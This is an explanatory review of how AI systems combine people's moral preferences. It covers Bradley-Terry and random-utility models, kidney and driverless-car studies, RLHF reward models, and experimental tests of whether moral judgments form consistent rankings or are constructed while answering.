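# How people hold and revise moral views: the models used to combine moral preferences for AI

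## How AI systems are built on people's moral preferences

Moral preference elicitation is a family of methods for building the moral views of many people into an AI system. Researchers show each participant a series of hypothetical cases, ask which of two options someone ought to choose in each, and fit a mathematical model to the answers. They then combine the results from different people into a single rule, which the system applies to cases no participant saw. Research groups have tried this for driverless cars that cannot avoid a crash, the distribution of donated food, and the choice of patients for kidney transplants. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) lists help with judicial deliberation as another possible use.

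One argument for building AI systems on people's moral preferences is that nobody has written down a set of ethical principles that philosophers accept and a computer can apply. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) argue in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* that designers can still automate ethical decisions by aggregating people's opinions about particular dilemmas.

The models used to combine people's moral preferences for AI come mostly from economics and the psychology of choice. They represent each person as having a fixed ranking of the options and treat answers that depart from it as random errors. This is a strong assumption about moral thinking. People might instead follow simple rules, form a view only when asked, or hold several values that do not fit on one scale. They also change their minds. Whether any of this harms the finished system depends on the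 details of the procedure.

### Cases, features and questions

Kidney allocation is one example. There are too few kidneys for everyone who needs one, and an available kidney often suits more than one patient, so a doctor, a hospital or a program has to choose who gets it. The designers of such a program must first decide which facts about a patient it may consider, known as *features*. The program then represents each patient as a short list of numbers, such as the years of life the transplant would add and the number of dependents.

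Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, let members of the public propose the features. They asked 100 online workers which attributes an allocation policy morally ought to take into account and which it ought not. Age came up 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, though the researchers note that their instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its count. The corresponding counts were 53 and 5 for health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, and 44 and 9 for general health. Dependents came fourth, with 18 and 5, and the researchers dropped them along with everything lower on the list. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, did include dependents in their kidney cases, along with past serious crimes. A feature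 that the designers leave out cannot influence the finished system, however much the participants care about it.

A *pairwise comparison* asks a person to choose between two options, and *elicitation* is the general name for collecting such answers to infer people's preferences. Freedman and colleagues described patients using three features with two values each: age (30 or 70), alcohol consumption (one drink a month or five a day), and other health problems (none that were major, or skin cancer in remission). That makes eight possible patients and 28 possible pairs, and each of 289 participants judged all 28. With more detailed descriptions, there are too many pairs for each participant to judge them all. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, five features with several values each allowed more than five million comparisons, but a session contained 60, so a model has to predict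 the remaining answers.

Boerstler and colleagues asked participants who *should* get the kidney, rather than whom they would give it to. Such an answer expresses a *moral preference*, which is a person's judgment of which option someone ought to choose when the choice may harm or help others. It may differ from what the person wants for herself, which is closer to what economists usually mean by a preference.

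### The model of one person

A *rational-choice model* assumes that each person has a single ranking of all the options and chooses by it. The ranking must be *complete*, meaning that for any two options she ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. It must also be *transitive*, meaning that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Both conditions are empirical claims about people, and psychologists have tested transitivity in particular.

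When a ranking of finitely many options meets both conditions, a *utility function* can represent it by assigning each option a number, with higher numbers for more preferred options. "Utility" here has little to do with happiness or benefit. Someone who thinks kidneys should go strictly to whoever has waited longest also has a utility function, which could be the number of months each patient has been on the waiting list. If only the order matters, many sets of numbers work equally well. For example, the numbers 3, 2, 1 and the numbers 100, 2, 1 describe the same ranking of three patients.

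Designers usually add a further assumption, which completeness and transitivity do not imply. They take a patient's utility to be a weighted sum of the features, with so much for each year of life gained and so much for each dependent. This makes the problem manageable, since a handful of weights then fixes the person's view of every possible patient. It also rules out some perfectly ordinary moral opinions, for instance that dependents should count only when the two patients stand to gain about the same number of years. (A designer can add extra terms to capture that, but has to think of them first.)

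People sometimes give contradictory answers, which a model with only a fixed ranking cannot account for. The *random-utility model* therefore adds noise: each time a person compares two patients, it adds a separate random amount to each patient's fixed utility and predicts that the person will choose the patient with the higher total. It follows that people will nearly always choose a patient whose fixed utility is much higher, and that their answers will split when the two fixed utilities are almost equal.

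The assumed shape of the noise determines the formula. Noothigattu and colleagues use noise that follows the normal bell curve, which gives the Thurstone-Mosteller model. Noise that follows a slightly lopsided curve, the Gumbel distribution, leads to the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

where u(A) and u(B) are the utilities, or scores, of the two options. Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, two points 0.88 and three points 0.95. Freedman and colleagues write the same model as a ratio, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)), where each p is the exponential of the corresponding u. They set the score of their most favoured patient (young, light drinker, otherwise healthy) at 1, and the fitted score for the same patient with skin cancer in remission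 came out at 0.236. The model therefore predicts that a randomly chosen participant will pick the first over the second with probability 1/1.236, or about 81 per cent.

To fit the model to one person, a program searches for the weights that make her actual answers as probable as possible. In a simulation with ten features, Noothigattu and colleagues gave artificial voters known weights, then tried to recover the group's choice among five options from the voters' answers. They got the right choice 84.3 per cent of the time with 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4 per cent of the time with 100. These figures are useful for planning a survey, but the artificial voters were built to follow the random-utility model, so the simulation did not test whether real people follow it.

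### Two people and one kidney

Suppose patient A would gain 20 years of life and has no dependents, while patient B would gain 10 years and has two dependents. Two people have answered enough questions for us to estimate how much weight each gives to years gained and to dependents.

| | Weight per life year | Weight per dependent | Score of A | Score of B | P(A over B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
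| Person 1 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.45 |
| Person 2 | 0.12 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.65 |

Person 1 values one dependent the same as 6.25 years of life, so B's two dependents narrowly outweigh A's ten extra years. Person 2 values a dependent the same as 2.5 years, and so favors A.

*Aggregation* combines these two views into one decision. If we count one vote per model for the patient it scores higher, the result is a tie. If we average the scores, A gets 2.0 and B gets 1.8, so A receives the kidney. We could also count each probability as a fraction of a vote, which gives A about 1.10 votes and B about 0.90. The two people's views stay the same throughout, but the results differ because each method gives a different weight to the size of the gap between scores, and person 2's gap is three times as wide as person 1's.

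The model gives no grounds for reading that gap as strength of conviction, because the gap also depends on how consistently a person answers. If person 1 made the same trade-off between years and dependents but answered far more consistently, her best-fitting weights could be four times as large, at 0.32 and 2.0. Her scores would then be 6.4 for A and 7.2 for B, and the probability that she picks A would fall to 0.31. The average would now favour B, by 4.5 to 4.4. A person can therefore gain influence over the outcome just by answering more consistently. Designers can remove this effect by rescaling everybody's weights to a common length, but the result then depends on whether they measure life gained in years or in decades.

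The people who built the early systems knew about the problem. Noothigattu and colleagues pointed out that if participants prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, it does not follow that the young patient's treatment has nine times the value. Freedman and colleagues made a similar point about their own scores and tested whether it mattered by replacing the fitted scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order. The simulated exchange matched almost the same kinds of patients, so in that application the result depended almost entirely on the order of the scores. Their sizes could matter a great deal in a system that weighs more years for one patient against fewer for several.

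### The first systems

The idea of giving votes to models of people goes back about a decade. In his lecture slides *Social Choice for Moral AI*, Conitzer traces it to a 2017 paper he co-wrote, which suggested letting "our models of multiple people's moral values vote over the relevant alternatives". Later writers called the approach virtual democracy, in which models stand in for voters who ideally would be consulted on every decision but cannot be. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, distinguish three ways of getting from many people's answers to one rule. Designers can pool all the answers and fit one model, fit a model for each person and let the models vote, or fit a model for each person and merge the models, usually by averaging their weights. Early systems tried all three methods between them.

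Freedman and colleagues pooled all 8,092 answers into a single Bradley-Terry model, so their scores describe a typical participant rather than any individual. They applied the scores to a simulated kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, and a program searches for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants. The program used the scores only to break ties between sets of equal size. Over five simulated years, the exchange found a donor for about 62 per cent of patients with or without the scores. With them, the most favoured kind of patient got a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the effect was on patient-donor pairs whose blood types make them hard to match, because the other pairs found matches at high rates anyway.

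Noothigattu and colleagues averaged moral preferences collected through Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. Each session has 13 dilemmas, which vary in features including the number and type of characters on each side (a pregnant woman, an athlete, a dog), whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. From more than 18 million comparisons, the researchers estimated separate weights on these features for each of 1.3 million people, then took the mean. This gives the car one set of weights for scoring its options in an emergency, when it has a fraction of a second to decide and cannot run a million models.

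Noothigattu and colleagues tested how much the averaging lost by comparing its choices with those of a vote among the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2 per cent of test cases with two options and in 95.1 per cent with ten, which is good evidence that the average represents the models fairly, at least for this population. The test does not measure how well the models represent the people, and there is some reason to doubt that they do so accurately. Each model had 23 features to weigh, but visitors had answered only about 14 questions each on average, which Noothigattu and colleagues concede may be too few for accurate individual models. They point to later work that improves the predictions by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, so that some people's answers inform the models of others. Averaging can also leave a minority with very little say when people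 disagree sharply, even if the individual models are perfect.

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) used voting and came closest of the three systems to real use. Lee and colleagues worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers carry surplus food to organisations that can distribute it. Donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and staff each built a model of how they thought donations should be allocated. For every new donation, the models rank the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings using the Borda voting rule, which gives an option more points the higher it ranks. A human dispatcher then sees the recommendation with an explanation. On past data, the system spread donations more equally than the dispatchers had, without losing efficiency, and participants said they were confident that the models represented their beliefs.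 Lee and colleagues also noticed that the way people built their models could influence the beliefs that resulted.

The largest use of the same mathematics is in language models. In a common way of training a chatbot, human raters compare two answers to the same prompt. The developers then train a second network, the reward model, to score answers so that the Bradley-Terry formula gives the raters' choices a high probability. They then train the chatbot further to produce answers with high scores. As Baharav and colleagues note, the classical version pools all raters' choices and fits one collective model. Many of the comparisons concern helpfulness or style and have no moral content. When a comparison does have moral content, the method assumes, as in the kidney studies, that raters judge the options on a scale from worse to better, with some random noise in their choices.

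### Prediction, description and authority

People who defend or attack these systems may be arguing about any of three claims: that the fitted model predicts people's choices, that it describes how people make those choices, or that a system ought to follow the model. Evidence for one claim can be very weak evidence for the others.

Prediction is the easiest to check, because researchers can compare the model's output with what participants chose. The results are respectable. Boerstler and colleagues report average accuracies of 91 and 89 per cent in their two kidney studies, using random forests, a flexible technique that combines many decision trees and does not assume a weighted sum. Noothigattu and colleagues report roughly 90 per cent for the food-donation models. But these averages mix easy cases with hard ones, and moral surveys are only needed for the hard ones.

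A model can predict a person's choices well and still be wrong about how she makes them. Suppose a third participant has one rule: the patient with more dependents gets the kidney, and years of life only settle ties. If no patient in the survey gains more than 20 years, a weighted sum with 1 point per dependent and 0.04 per year will always pick the same patient as she does, since 20 years add only 0.8 points. But suppose the hospital then has to choose between a patient who would gain 30 years and has no dependents and another who would gain two years and has one. The model scores them 1.2 and 1.08 and picks the first, while she would pick the second. Boerstler and colleagues acknowledge that the best-fitting model "may not be the true model the participant uses". The survey data could not have revealed this error. Since the system is meant to handle new cases, even a designer who cares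 only about prediction has reason to care whether the model describes how people actually decide.

Accuracy doesn't settle whether a model's moral judgments should have authority, since an accurate model of a prejudiced person gives prejudiced answers. Conitzer raises the worry that learning from people will at best reproduce current human moral judgment, but hopes that a group may do better than its members because individual errors get outvoted. That works for errors that differ from person to person, but a bias that most participants share would survive the vote and might look like a consensus. Conitzer also asks whose preferences should count and which voting rule to use, and the data can't answer either question.

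The builders of the early systems made fairly modest claims for them. Freedman and colleagues do not recommend their weights for a real exchange, because the participants were online workers who may not represent the public and had no expert advice on, for example, the outlook for a patient with skin cancer in remission. Noothigattu and colleagues would let their system decide only when no technical measure could avoid the crash and no legal rule settled the matter.

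How well a model must capture people's moral reasoning depends on what the system is for. A roughly correct order of patients may be enough to break ties between equally large sets of transplants. If a system is presented as deciding the way the participants would have, it needs a good account of how they think, because people's reasons affect whether anyone should defer to their answers. If a participant put the patient with dependents first because she had thought about what the children would lose, a hospital has some reason to follow her answer. If she did it because comparing one number was the quickest way through 60 questions, the hospital has much less reason to follow it, but the fitted weights could be the same in both cases.

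## The case that moral views work like a consistent ranking

Economists who describe people with utility functions usually claim only that people choose *as if* they consulted such a function, not that they actually do. The same function can therefore represent two people who make the same choices for different reasons. The claim can still be false, because if a person's choices contradict one another in certain ways, no ranking could have produced them, whatever she was thinking.

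The function need not be selfish either. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi distinguished what a person wants, which usually favours herself and those close to her, from her *ethical preferences*, the ones she has when she considers everyone's interests impartially. He expected both to be consistent. In *Giving According to GARP* (2002), James Andreoni and John Miller tested whether people are consistent when they give. They had people divide tokens with someone else and varied how much a token was worth to each of them. Some participants kept everything, some evened out the payoffs, and some gave the tokens to whoever would gain more from them. Nearly everyone's choices were consistent enough for a utility function that includes both people's payoffs to represent them.

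Even the thought "what if everybody did that?" fits the format. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020) models people as comparing the utility of a world where nobody does the act with that of a world where everyone who wants to do it does. In the model, the greater the loss, the less likely people are to call the act acceptable, following the same kind of S-shaped formula as the Bradley-Terry model. But the format is so flexible that finding a function to fit a handful of choices proves little. Better evidence comes from experiments that gave people many chances to contradict themselves.

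### Catching a contradiction

The usual test is the *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP. Suppose a food charity can deliver to families or to elderly people living alone, and it asks a volunteer what split would be right. On Monday, because of the routes, serving one more family means serving two fewer elderly people. On Tuesday, it means serving one fewer.

| | Possible deliveries (families, elderly people) | Volunteer's choice |
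|---|---|---|
| Monday | (3, 0), (2, 2), (1, 4), (0, 6) | (3, 0) |
| Tuesday | (4, 0), (3, 1), (2, 2), (1, 3), (0, 4) | (1, 3) |

Each choice looks reasonable, but together they are inconsistent. On Monday she could have chosen (1, 4), which is better than (1, 3) because it serves one more person and nobody loses. She chose (3, 0) instead, so she must rank (3, 0) above (1, 3). On Tuesday she could have chosen (3, 1), which is better than (3, 0) for the same reason. She chose (1, 3) instead, so she must also rank (1, 3) above (3, 0). No ranking on which it is better to serve more people can produce both choices.

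GARP rules out such contradictions, including those that appear only when a chain of choices links several days. Anyone who always picks the best option according to such a ranking will satisfy it. In the 1960s, the economist Sydney Afriat proved that, conversely, if a person's choices along straight-line trade-offs like these never violate GARP, some utility function represents them all. The as-if claim can therefore be tested precisely, using only one answer from the person in each situation.

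### Civilians and soldiers

In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) applied this test to moral intuitions. Most experiments on moral dilemmas offer two extreme options, such as pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley or letting it kill five workers. Guzmán and colleagues used a dilemma that also allows compromises. Country A is certain to win a war against country B, and the more of B's civilians A bombs, the sooner B surrenders and the fewer soldiers die. In one version, 6 million soldiers from the two sides die if A kills no civilians, and almost none die if it kills 3 million. A can also choose one of two options between these extremes.

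The participants were 1,745 American adults recruited online, and each responded to 21 versions of the dilemma. The number of soldiers at risk ranged from 2 to 7 million, and killing each civilian saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. Six versions offered only the two extremes. Participants were asked to choose what *felt* morally right, which might differ from what they thought was right. Everyone went through the 21 versions twice. In one round the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

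Seventy-one per cent of participants compromised by choosing an intermediate option at least once. Guzmán and colleagues then counted each person's GARP violations, which could number up to 152 across the 21 versions. The table compares the results from the round with unwilling civilians and conscripted soldiers to those from three simulated populations.

| | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median violations |
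|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulated: random answers | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Simulated: answers drawn from different participants | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: consistent people who slip once | 39% | 76% | 1 |

The people who compromised between sparing civilians and minimising deaths are the most informative. They had many chances to contradict themselves, and most never did. Someone who always spares every civilian or always minimises the number of deaths passes the consistency test automatically, so their score is weak evidence. A simulation that draws answers from different participants reproduces the average response to every version of the dilemma, but its artificial people are highly inconsistent. The real participants' consistency therefore comes from how each person's answers fit together.

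Participants also reacted sensibly to who had consented to the war. Guzmán and colleagues fitted a function to the average answers, which they call a rightness function because, as Guzmán and colleagues explain in a footnote, "utility" is too easy to confuse with utilitarianism. With one parameter rounded to 2, it is

v = √(αc) + √((1 − α)s)

where c is the number of civilians spared, s is the number of soldiers saved, and α is the weight on civilians. The fitted α was 0.61 when neither group was willing. It rose to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered, and fell to 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. Suppose each civilian killed saves two soldiers. The most right option is then to save about 56 per cent of the soldiers if they are conscripts and the civilians opposed the war, about a third if the soldiers volunteered, and about two-thirds if the civilians supported the war. If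 each civilian killed saves four soldiers, the 56 per cent rises to 72.

Because of the square roots, each further million lives in a group counts for a little less than the last, so an intermediate option can come out best. Under a plain weighted sum, αc + (1 − α)s, one extreme or the other always comes out best, unless the two tie exactly. The models that researchers fitted to the Moral Machine data add up characters in this way. The war experiment is therefore good evidence that people judged as if by a ranking, but it is also evidence against the formula that designers most often use to represent that ranking.

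It is also unclear how long the ranking lasts. Between the two rounds, 78 per cent of participants changed at least some of their judgments, and 86 per cent of those who did had seven or fewer violations in both rounds. Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the mind builds a rightness function on the spot for each situation and then discards it. But a permanent ranking that included willingness among its features would produce the same answers. If people have a permanent ranking, a designer can ask about enough features and expect the fitted weights to predict judgments in new cases. If they build a new function each time, weights from one kind of case may predict judgments in another poorly, even for a person who is perfectly consistent within each.

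Guzmán and colleagues also say the result refutes Joshua Greene's *dual-process model*, in which an alarm-like emotion leads people to rule out harming the bystander, while deliberate reasoning leads them to count lives. Greene and Fiery Cushman had suggested that both responses are non-negotiable demands, so no compromise would feel right. Greene replied that his model does not rule out compromises. In *Reply to Greene* (2023), Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues answer that the model still cannot explain compromises that satisfy the axioms of rational choice.

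Guzmán and colleagues go too far when they say that no inflexible rule can produce compromises that satisfy GARP, because "always go halfway" does. Someone who spares half the civilians and saves half the soldiers in every version chooses exactly as if she were maximising c × s, so apart from rounding she would never violate the axiom. Any other fixed percentage works too. Not everybody can have followed such a rule, because the share of soldiers saved rose with the number of soldiers each civilian death would save. But a participant could pass the test without weighing anything, which is consistent with the as-if claim because that claim is only about what people choose.

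The dilemma also gave people explicit numbers of soldiers and civilians to trade off. *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making*, a 2025 eye-tracking paper, objects that real situations do not come with such numbers, so it is uncertain whether people make these trade-offs when nobody sets them out. A kidney survey does set them out, which makes it more like the war experiment than ordinary life in this respect.

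### One order with errors, or several orders

It is harder to see how anyone would rank disloyalty against cruelty than civilians against soldiers, who can at least be counted. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues (2025) tested whether people rank violations of different moral principles transitively. They used seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory, an account of the basic kinds of moral concern: authority, fairness, liberty, loyalty, sanctity, care for people's feelings and care for their physical well-being. A typical question asks whether it is worse for a boy to set traps for stray cats or for an American ambassador to joke in Britain about how stupid Americans are. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) later borrowed the design for *Do large language models rank moral values?*

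People do not always answer the same pair in the same way, so a single cycle in someone's answers (A worse than B, B worse than C, C worse than A) may be just a slip. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) criticised *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a study by Kalenscher and colleagues, for scoring people with an index of intransitivity that was not based on any model of how choices vary. A proper test needs such a model, and there are two main candidates.

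In one model, a person has a single ranking and sometimes departs from it in error, but she follows it at least half the time for every pair of options. Researchers call this the *weak utility model*. A stricter version allows fewer errors. Wasson and colleagues, for instance, require her to follow the ranking at least 90 per cent of the time on every pair.

The other is a mixture of several orders, which researchers call the *general random utility model*. In this model, the person makes no errors. She has several transitive rankings, and a different one may apply each time she answers, perhaps because her mood or focus has changed. The random-utility models used to build AI systems are special cases, since adding fresh noise to each option's utility produces a new ranking. The general version makes no assumptions about how the noise is distributed.

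A person's choices can fit a mixture of rankings but no single order, or the reverse. Suppose a person has three rankings, XYZ, YZX and ZXY, and uses each a third of the time. Two of the three put X above Y, two put Y above Z, and two put Z above X. Over many trials she will therefore pick X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, each about 67 per cent of the time. These majority choices form a cycle, so no single order fits them, even though each answer came from a transitive ranking. Now suppose someone always picks X over Y and Y over Z, but picks X over Z half the time. The single order XYZ just about fits her choices. A mixture does not, because every ranking that puts X above Y and Y above Z also puts X above Z, so she should have picked X over Z every time.

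The second case illustrates a general condition. Writing P(XY) for the probability of choosing X over Y, any mixture of transitive orders must satisfy

P(XY) + P(YZ) − P(XZ) ≤ 1

for every three options. With up to five options, checking all such triples settles whether a mixture fits. With seven there are further conditions, so Wasson and colleagues had a computer search for a blend of all 5,040 possible orders that reproduces the observed probabilities.

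Regenwetter and colleagues tested 28 people and found that everyone's data were consistent both with a single order plus errors and with a mixture of orders. The stricter model, which allowed few errors, did badly. A statistical comparison that penalises models for being able to fit almost anything favoured the mixture. The study therefore best supports the view that people's moral rankings are orderly at any one moment but vary from one moment to the next. The sample is small, but the test was far from trivial, since someone who answered all 21 pairs of seven principles by tossing a coin would have only a 0.24 per cent chance of producing a transitive order.

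If the mixture model is right, a 60–40 split in someone's answers reflects her moral views, and a designer who treats the 40 per cent as error discards part of them. Under the one-order model, the designer should instead recover her underlying ranking and ignore the rest.

None of this establishes the Bradley-Terry model, which satisfies both looser models but is much stricter. If someone picks X over Y 73 per cent of the time and Y over Z 73 per cent of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that they will pick X over Z 88 per cent of the time. Someone who did so only 60 per cent of the time would fit both a single order and a mixture, but not Bradley-Terry. *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*, a paper about measuring how much people like things, adds that the model requires each comparison to be independent of what else is on offer. Someone's preference for clementines over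 grapefruit must be the same whether the other options are all citrus fruit or include cheesecake. This requirement can easily fail when some options resemble each other.

Transitive answers also don't show how a person arrived at them. In *Measurements of Rationality*, a study of non-moral decisions, people who accepted an option if it was good enough on every feature were as transitive as people who weighed all the features together. Only 40 per cent of people who went by the most important feature first respected transitivity. All these tests keep the form of the question fixed. But *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) found that people's view of which of two actions is worse can flip when the form changes.

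The blog post *Intransitivity Is Invisible* argues that people's rankings of ordinary things, such as foods or charities, look mostly transitive with some errors, so error is also the best explanation when moral intuitions form a cycle. On this view, even if the moral truth were intransitive, human judgment would be too noisy to reveal it. Error is a sensible default explanation for a stray cycle, but it would be a bad explanation for one that the same person repeats reliably.

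### Models fitted to moral dilemmas

Defenders also point to how well utility models fit people's choices. In *A Subjective Utilitarian Theory of Moral Judgment* (2016), Dale Cohen and Minkyung Ahn estimated how much people value a wide range of things, then used those estimates to predict which of two they would save in a dilemma. The closer two things were in value, the more people's choices split and the longer they took to decide. On this account, a dilemma is hard when the options are close in value, just as it is hard to tell which of two similar weights is heavier, and no special clash between emotion and reason is needed to explain the difficulty. However, the study measured personal value, which may differ from a judgment about what someone ought to save.

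*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applies a similar idea to the Moral Machine and also addresses the problem that each visitor answers only a few questions. It describes the website's characters by abstract features, such as being old, female or a doctor, and models each outcome's utility as a weighted sum of those features. The probability of swerving then follows the same S-shaped formula as in Bradley-Terry.

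They added a *hierarchical Bayesian model*, which estimates each person's weights partly from other people's answers. It assumes that the weights of people in a group, such as a country, vary around a group average. The program estimates that average, how widely people differ, and which weights tend to go together. If people who place a high value on infants usually place a high value on pregnant women too, a visitor who saves several infants will get a higher estimated weight for pregnant women before she has seen one. The fewer answers she has given, the closer the program keeps her weights to the group's average.

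Kim and colleagues took the first 13 answers from each of 10,000 visitors, fitted the model to the first eight and predicted the other five. They did this for groups of 4 to 128 people. The predictions improved as the group grew, and they beat those of both a model that gave everyone the same weights and a model that estimated each person in isolation, which gained nothing from a larger group. This is decent evidence that people differ in their weights and that the differences have a pattern. But part of the improvement comes from assuming that a visitor resembles the others in the group, which is risky for anyone with unusual views.

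Kim and colleagues also looked at response times, which they had not used to fit the model. In 22,451 judgments by 1,727 American visitors, people took longer, on average, when the model put the probability of swerving near 50 per cent. We would expect this if people compare overall values and find close calls difficult. The result goes slightly beyond the as-if claim because it is evidence about how people decide as well as what they choose. It isn't conclusive, since a person torn between two simple rules might also take longer, and it doesn't settle whether rule-based models predict moral choices better.

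### When averaging produces a ranking

The most serious objection to the evidence on transitivity comes from a study in which Wasson and colleagues gave the seven-principle test to five language models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. They took one-sentence descriptions of violations from an existing collection, sorted them into six groups from severe to mild, and presented each pair within a group in both orders. This gave 12 sets of 21 comparisons for each model, or 60 sets in all. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or symbol before it produces one, so the researchers could read the probability of answering "1" or "2" directly, without repeating the question.

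Most of the 60 sets showed weak structure or none. A single order fitted 36 of them, but only 8 passed the stricter 90 per cent version of the test. A mixture of orders fitted 13. Swapping which situation came first changed the ranking, or the way the answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok's answers put physical harm at the top of the list of wrongs, but second from the bottom when the situations were swapped.

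Then Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets and ran the tests again. The averaged answers of four of the five models fitted both a single order and a mixture. All four ranked physical harm first and disloyalty last, as did most people in Regenwetter and colleagues' study. But for these models, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any individual set, so the averages alone would make it look as if machines and humans shared a stable moral hierarchy. Gemini's averaged answers fitted a mixture even though none of its 12 sets did.

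The reason is partly mathematical. If two sets of probabilities each fit a mixture of orders, their average must fit one too, since it is a bigger mixture. The reverse does not hold, so averaging can create a fit but never destroy one. Suppose, for example, that someone's answers form a cycle one day, with X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, and the opposite cycle the next. Neither day's answers fit any transitive order, but their average is 50 per cent on every pair, which fits a mixture. Someone who always picks whichever option comes first would also average 50 per cent on every pair if the researchers swapped the options on half the trials. For a single order with errors, averaging can hide cycles, but it can also produce one from two sets that each had a clear order.

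The results do not show that people are as inconsistent as these models. Wasson and colleagues had to switch off the models' step-by-step reasoning and took each answer from the first symbol of the output. A model that reasons before answering may behave differently. The researchers also relied on human ratings of which principle each violation belonged to and how bad it was, without checking that the models' answers reflected the same classification.

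Researchers can't tell a person's probability of choosing X over Y from one answer, so they have to ask repeatedly and pool the replies. Wasson and colleagues count Regenwetter and colleagues' study among those that pool. Pooling is harmless if the repeated questions are identical and the person's tendencies stay the same throughout, because it then estimates the probability that the models describe. But if the questions use different stories for the same principle, or the person's way of choosing shifts during the session, the pooled figures may not match any set of answers she gave. The mixture model, which did best in the human study with a perfect score of 28 out of 28, is also the one that pooling can help but not hurt, so its success is weaker evidence than that score suggests.

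This objection does not apply to the war experiment, because Guzmán and colleagues counted each person's violations in a single pass through the 21 versions, with no repeated trials to average. The evidence for consistent rankings is therefore strongest for trade-offs between numbers of lives. It is weaker for conflicts between different moral principles, where some philosophers doubt that a single ranking exists.

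A similar check could be done for kidney allocation. Freedman and colleagues had every participant judge every pair of patients, then fitted a single set of scores to the pooled answers. Those scores would form a ranking even if individual participants answered inconsistently. A direct test of whether each participant had a consistent ranking would be to count the cycles in their 28 answers and compare that count with the number expected from occasional slips.

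## The case that moral choices follow simple rules and are formed while answering

Rational-choice models assume that people have a consistent ranking of their options. They also assume *procedure invariance*, which means that logically equivalent ways of asking should reveal the same ranking. For example, someone who would choose A over B should also be willing to pay more for A. Psychologists have known for more than fifty years that procedure invariance often fails for gambles, and there is now evidence that it fails for some moral questions too.

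In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic had students choose between pairs of bets and later put a price on each bet separately. There were 261 students. One bet in each pair was more likely to win, and the other paid more. A pair like this might offer a 90 per cent chance of $10 and a 30 per cent chance of $35. People who chose the likelier bet often put a higher price on the other one. Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, so the price depends mostly on the size of the prize, while people choosing between bets have no such starting point.

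Results like these led to the idea of *preference construction*. As Slovic argues in *The construction of preference*, people often form a preference while answering, whereas theories of rational choice assume that the answer reveals one they already had. A reversal alone doesn't prove this, because a person might have a settled ranking and report it with a bias that depends on the question. A designer could then try to estimate the bias and remove it. But if the person had no ranking before the question, the designer has no underlying ranking to recover, and whoever chooses the form of the question partly determines the answer.

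People can form their moral preferences while answering and still be consistent. Guzmán and colleagues think their participants built their rankings on the spot, and most were consistent. We can tell that people are forming preferences this way only when something makes them switch methods.

### Survival or suffering

Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, tried to reverse people's judgments of which treatment was more ethical. They wrote nine pairs of treatment programmes for an invented cancer. In each pair, one programme saved more patients, while the other spared patients an unpleasant symptom, such as mouth sores or chronic depression. Some participants chose which programme was more ethical to fund, and others rated each programme on a nine-point scale. A third group did a *matching* task, filling in a missing survival figure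 so that the two programmes would be equally ethical.

Matching reveals a preference indirectly. Suppose programme A saves 50 per cent of patients but leaves them with mouth sores, while programme B saves 45 per cent and prevents the sores. A participant who is not shown A's figure writes 47 as the percentage that would make the two programmes equally good. This implies that she prefers A at 50 per cent. If she picks B when she sees both figures, her answers conflict. Her choice implies that preventing the sores is worth more than five percentage points of survival, but her matching answer implies that it is worth two.

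Lemli and Landy analysed the answers of 149 American adults in this experiment. With ties left out, people who did the matching task favoured the programme with better survival in 85 per cent of pairs, compared with 60 per cent for people who chose or rated. The gap appeared in all nine pairs. Choosing and rating gave similar results (57 and 62 per cent).

These were different people, so no individual had necessarily contradicted herself. Lemli and Landy therefore had 138 students do the matching task in one session and either choose or rate in another, at least 13 days apart. The students favoured better survival in 59 per cent of pairs when matching and in 44 per cent when choosing or rating. Depending on the pair, 24 to 33 per cent of answers switched in the predicted direction, towards survival in the matching task, but 13 to 22 per cent switched the other way. No group did the same task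 twice, so some of the switching in both directions may have occurred simply because people's answers vary over two weeks. The effect of the question's form looks real, but it is a good deal smaller than the raw number of reversals. A safer measure is the excess of predicted switches over opposite ones, which ranges from 4 percentage points for joint pain to 19 for chest pain.

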